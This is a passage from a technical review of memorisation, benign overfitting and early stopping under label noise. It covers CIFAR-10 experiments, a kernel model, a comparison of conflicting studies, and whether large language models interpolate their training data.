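### Cats, dogs and cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tracked memorisation and prediction separately in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (October 2026). Their training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs. Memorisation error was the share of training cars for which the network's output differed from the random label.

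They compared six kinds of network. The simplest had fixed random filters and trained only its output weights. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28 layers. They chose the widths so that each network had about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per example. They ran the fully trained networks for 1,500 epochs with the squared loss and a constant learning rate, without data augmentation or weight decay. Each curve is an average over about 30 random initializations.

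The network with fixed filters and the smaller or shallower trained networks behaved as the classical account predicts. Their test error fell at first, then rose as they memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label. Further training did little harm, so stopping early would not have visibly helped.

After 1,500 epochs, the squared loss of these networks was still above zero and slowly falling. The networks assigned every car the class given by its random label, but their outputs did not exactly equal the labels. This still counts as interpolation here, because the definition concerns only the predicted class.

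Memorising the random labels of cars may do less harm than usual, because new cats and dogs rarely look like cars and so seldom fall in the same part of the input space. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore replaced the cars with 1,400 more randomly labelled cats and dogs. About half of these labels are right by chance, so the label noise rate η is about 10%.

At about 10 and 100 parameters per example, the deeper networks still reached their lowest average test error after memorising every random label. Their test error then rose less than that of the two simplest networks, but for some of them the final error was still visibly higher than the lowest. This version of the experiment is the closest to the theory of label noise, and its results are somewhat weaker than those with cars.

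The other controls changed the training:

- **A stronger training method.** Five networks with about 2.7 million parameters each trained on 6,144 images with the cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a falling learning rate. After they had memorised the random labels, their test error stayed nearly constant, in most cases up to epoch 2,000. Random labels on cats and dogs gave the same picture.
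- **The optimiser.** Halving the learning rate, using larger batches, removing momentum or switching to Adam changed the size of the gap between final and best error. In every case, the large deep networks had a smaller gap than the two-layer ones.
- **Data and noise.** For one residual network, the number of images ranged from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of random labels went up to 80%. It memorised all the random labels in each case, and its test error stayed close to its lowest value.

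In the last control, the test error settled at substantially different levels. Part of this variation is unrelated to memorisation, because more random labels in a training set of fixed size leave fewer correct ones to learn from. The experiments therefore measure how much training too long raises the test error, but not the full effect of wrong labels.

### A kernel model with three regimes

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler model to show that interpolation can be the best stopping point even with many random labels. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, n is a constant multiple of d, and the true label is the sign of the input's inner product with a fixed random direction. The label noise rate η is half the share of random labels.

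The predictor is a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. Each similarity depends only on the inner product of the two inputs. When d is large, the matrix of similarities within the training set is approximately

K = A·G + B·I,

apart from a constant that does not affect the errors. Here G contains the inner products divided by d, and I is the identity matrix. The first term can learn a linear rule that applies to new inputs. The second connects each example only to itself, so it can store individual labels.

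Haas and colleagues obtained the same form by adding narrow spikes to a smooth kernel. Here too, a model trained until it fits every label makes the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression, with penalty b = B/A. The kernel therefore regularises the predictions even though training adds no penalty.

The best penalty is the ratio of the label variance that a linear function of the input cannot explain to the variance that it can. The explained share is (2/π)(1 − 2η)², so this ratio is

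b* = π/(2(1 − 2η)²) − 1.

It is about 0.94 for η = 5%, 1.45 for η = 10% and 5.3 for η = 25%. The behaviour during training depends on whether b is below, at or above this value.

| Kernel | Test error during training | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| b below b* | Falls, then rises | Higher than with early stopping |
| b equal to b* | Falls until every label is fitted | The lowest of any kernel in the family at any time |
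| b above b* | Falls until every label is fitted | Higher than at b* |

The boundary does not depend on n/d or on the size of the starting weights. If b is too small, early stopping supplies some of the missing regularisation but never quite matches the error at b*, whereas adding the missing amount as an explicit ridge penalty does. For a kernel with b = 1.9, early stopping helps only if η is above about 13%, and the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their diagram are between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

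The lowest error in this family can occur exactly at interpolation and still be far from the best possible. With η = 5%, their formula gives a clean test error at b* of about 25% when n = 1.5d and about 14% when n = 5d, while the true rule makes no errors.

They also trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel on 3,072 of the CIFAR-10 images of cats, dogs and cars. The kernel's width determined whether late training raised the test error. The final error also varied considerably with width, and a kernel that gained little from early stopping was not necessarily the most accurate.

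None of this explains the deep networks, because the kernel's features are fixed, whereas a network learns its own. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training could produce features with a suitable balance. Their boundary may also shift if the true rule lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, as it could well do for images.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares the final network with.

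| Study | Comparison for the final network | Result with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mallinar and colleagues | The best possible error, as n grows | Levels off well above it |
| Wen and colleagues | The same network at its best epoch | Worse, but less so for wider networks |
| Kubo and colleagues | The same network at earlier epochs | The deepest one improves again |
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová | The same network at its best epoch | Little or no worse if large and deep |

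Whether early stopping helps a network does not determine whether its overfitting is benign. Suppose the Bayes error is 2%, and a network's clean test error falls to 12% during training and stays there, however much data we add. The overfitting is tempered, even though early stopping would not help. Now suppose another network's final error is one percentage point above its best-epoch error when n = 1,000 and 0.1 points above it when n = 100,000, with both errors tending to the Bayes error as n grows. Early stopping would help at every n, but the overfitting is benign.

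Wen and colleagues knew that their criterion differed from the theoretical one, but they assumed that the accuracy gap between the best and last epochs is a good substitute for the gap between the last epoch's accuracy and the best possible accuracy. The assumption holds for their linear model, in which an early-stopped classifier comes close to the best possible error. It fails for the kernel model at b*, where the first gap is zero and the second can be 25 percentage points.

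Wen and colleagues and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová both compare a network with its own best epoch, so different measures do not explain all of the difference in their results. The number of parameters per example may explain part of it. Both studies used a 16-layer Wide ResNet at four times its basic width, with about 2.7 million parameters. That is about 55 parameters per example for the 50,000 images of Wen and colleagues and about 440 for the 6,144 images of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

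The number of parameters per example cannot be the whole explanation, however. The ResNet-18 of Wen and colleagues had about 200 parameters per example and still got worse, while some networks in the later study had about 100 and did not. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the use of weight decay and the length of training.

The difficulty of the task may also matter. Telling a 0 from a 1 is easy, so an early-stopped network makes hardly any mistakes and any harm from memorising is easy to see. Telling cats from dogs with a few thousand small pictures is much harder. A network may keep learning useful details from the correct labels while it memorises the wrong ones, and the improvement could hide the harm. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

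It is difficult to compare a network with the best possible predictor on real images, because nobody knows the Bayes error. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proposes a measure that does not require it. Every interpolating method must store the same amount of label noise, about 0.47 bits per example for two classes and η = 10%. Methods differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on the particular training sample. Nikolaou measures this dependence by the entropy of the prediction over many training samples, which is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

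In an artificial task with 4,096 examples, five methods fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly. The excess error was 0.5 percentage points for a random forest but 12.5 for one-nearest-neighbour classification. The new measure ranked all five methods correctly, though it can miss errors that occur whichever training sample is used. For image networks, it could show how much the memorised labels affect new predictions, which comparing epochs cannot.

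### Do current large models interpolate?

Large language models mostly do not fit all their training data. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so interpolation would mean ranking the actual next token first at every position in the training text. Many continuations are usually possible, and this uncertainty acts like label noise.

A model trained on trillions of tokens has far too little capacity to memorise them all. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model they mention, trained on 15 trillion tokens, could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Even if each token contained only one unpredictable bit, the model would have room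 for about one five-hundredth of the total. It can still memorise particular passages, especially repeated ones.

Training also uses most of this text only once or a few times. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that single-epoch training is common for modern language models and causes so little overfitting that developers of large models leave out dropout, a standard protection against it. In the paper's experiments, models performed better without dropout. In single-epoch training, every step uses new data, so the difference between stopping early and training to interpolation hardly arises.

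This could change as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that each year web text grows by 3% and the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They simulated a shortage by training repeatedly on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, the loss on held-out text fell at first but rose after too many epochs. More parameters did not prevent this, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

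Stronger regularisation fixed this. With weight decay about 30 times the usual value, the held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging several separately trained models lowered the loss further. For very large ensembles, the best members trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each overfitted more. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different features of the data.

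Other experiments also found that repeating text was harmful. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 epochs reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16. The loss then rose until the end of training, finishing well above its level after one epoch. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that fill in text in any order instead of from left to right. Larger models began to overfit earlier, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when they widened image networks.

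In the diffusion models, the held-out loss typically began to rise long before accuracy on test questions began to fall. A model can assign very low probabilities to some correct tokens, which raises the loss, without changing many of its top choices. The image studies that report classification error are therefore not directly comparable with the language studies that report loss.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes the question of whether interpolation can ever be benign in language modelling. Models fine-tuned for many epochs on small labelled datasets are more likely to interpolate than models in pretraining.
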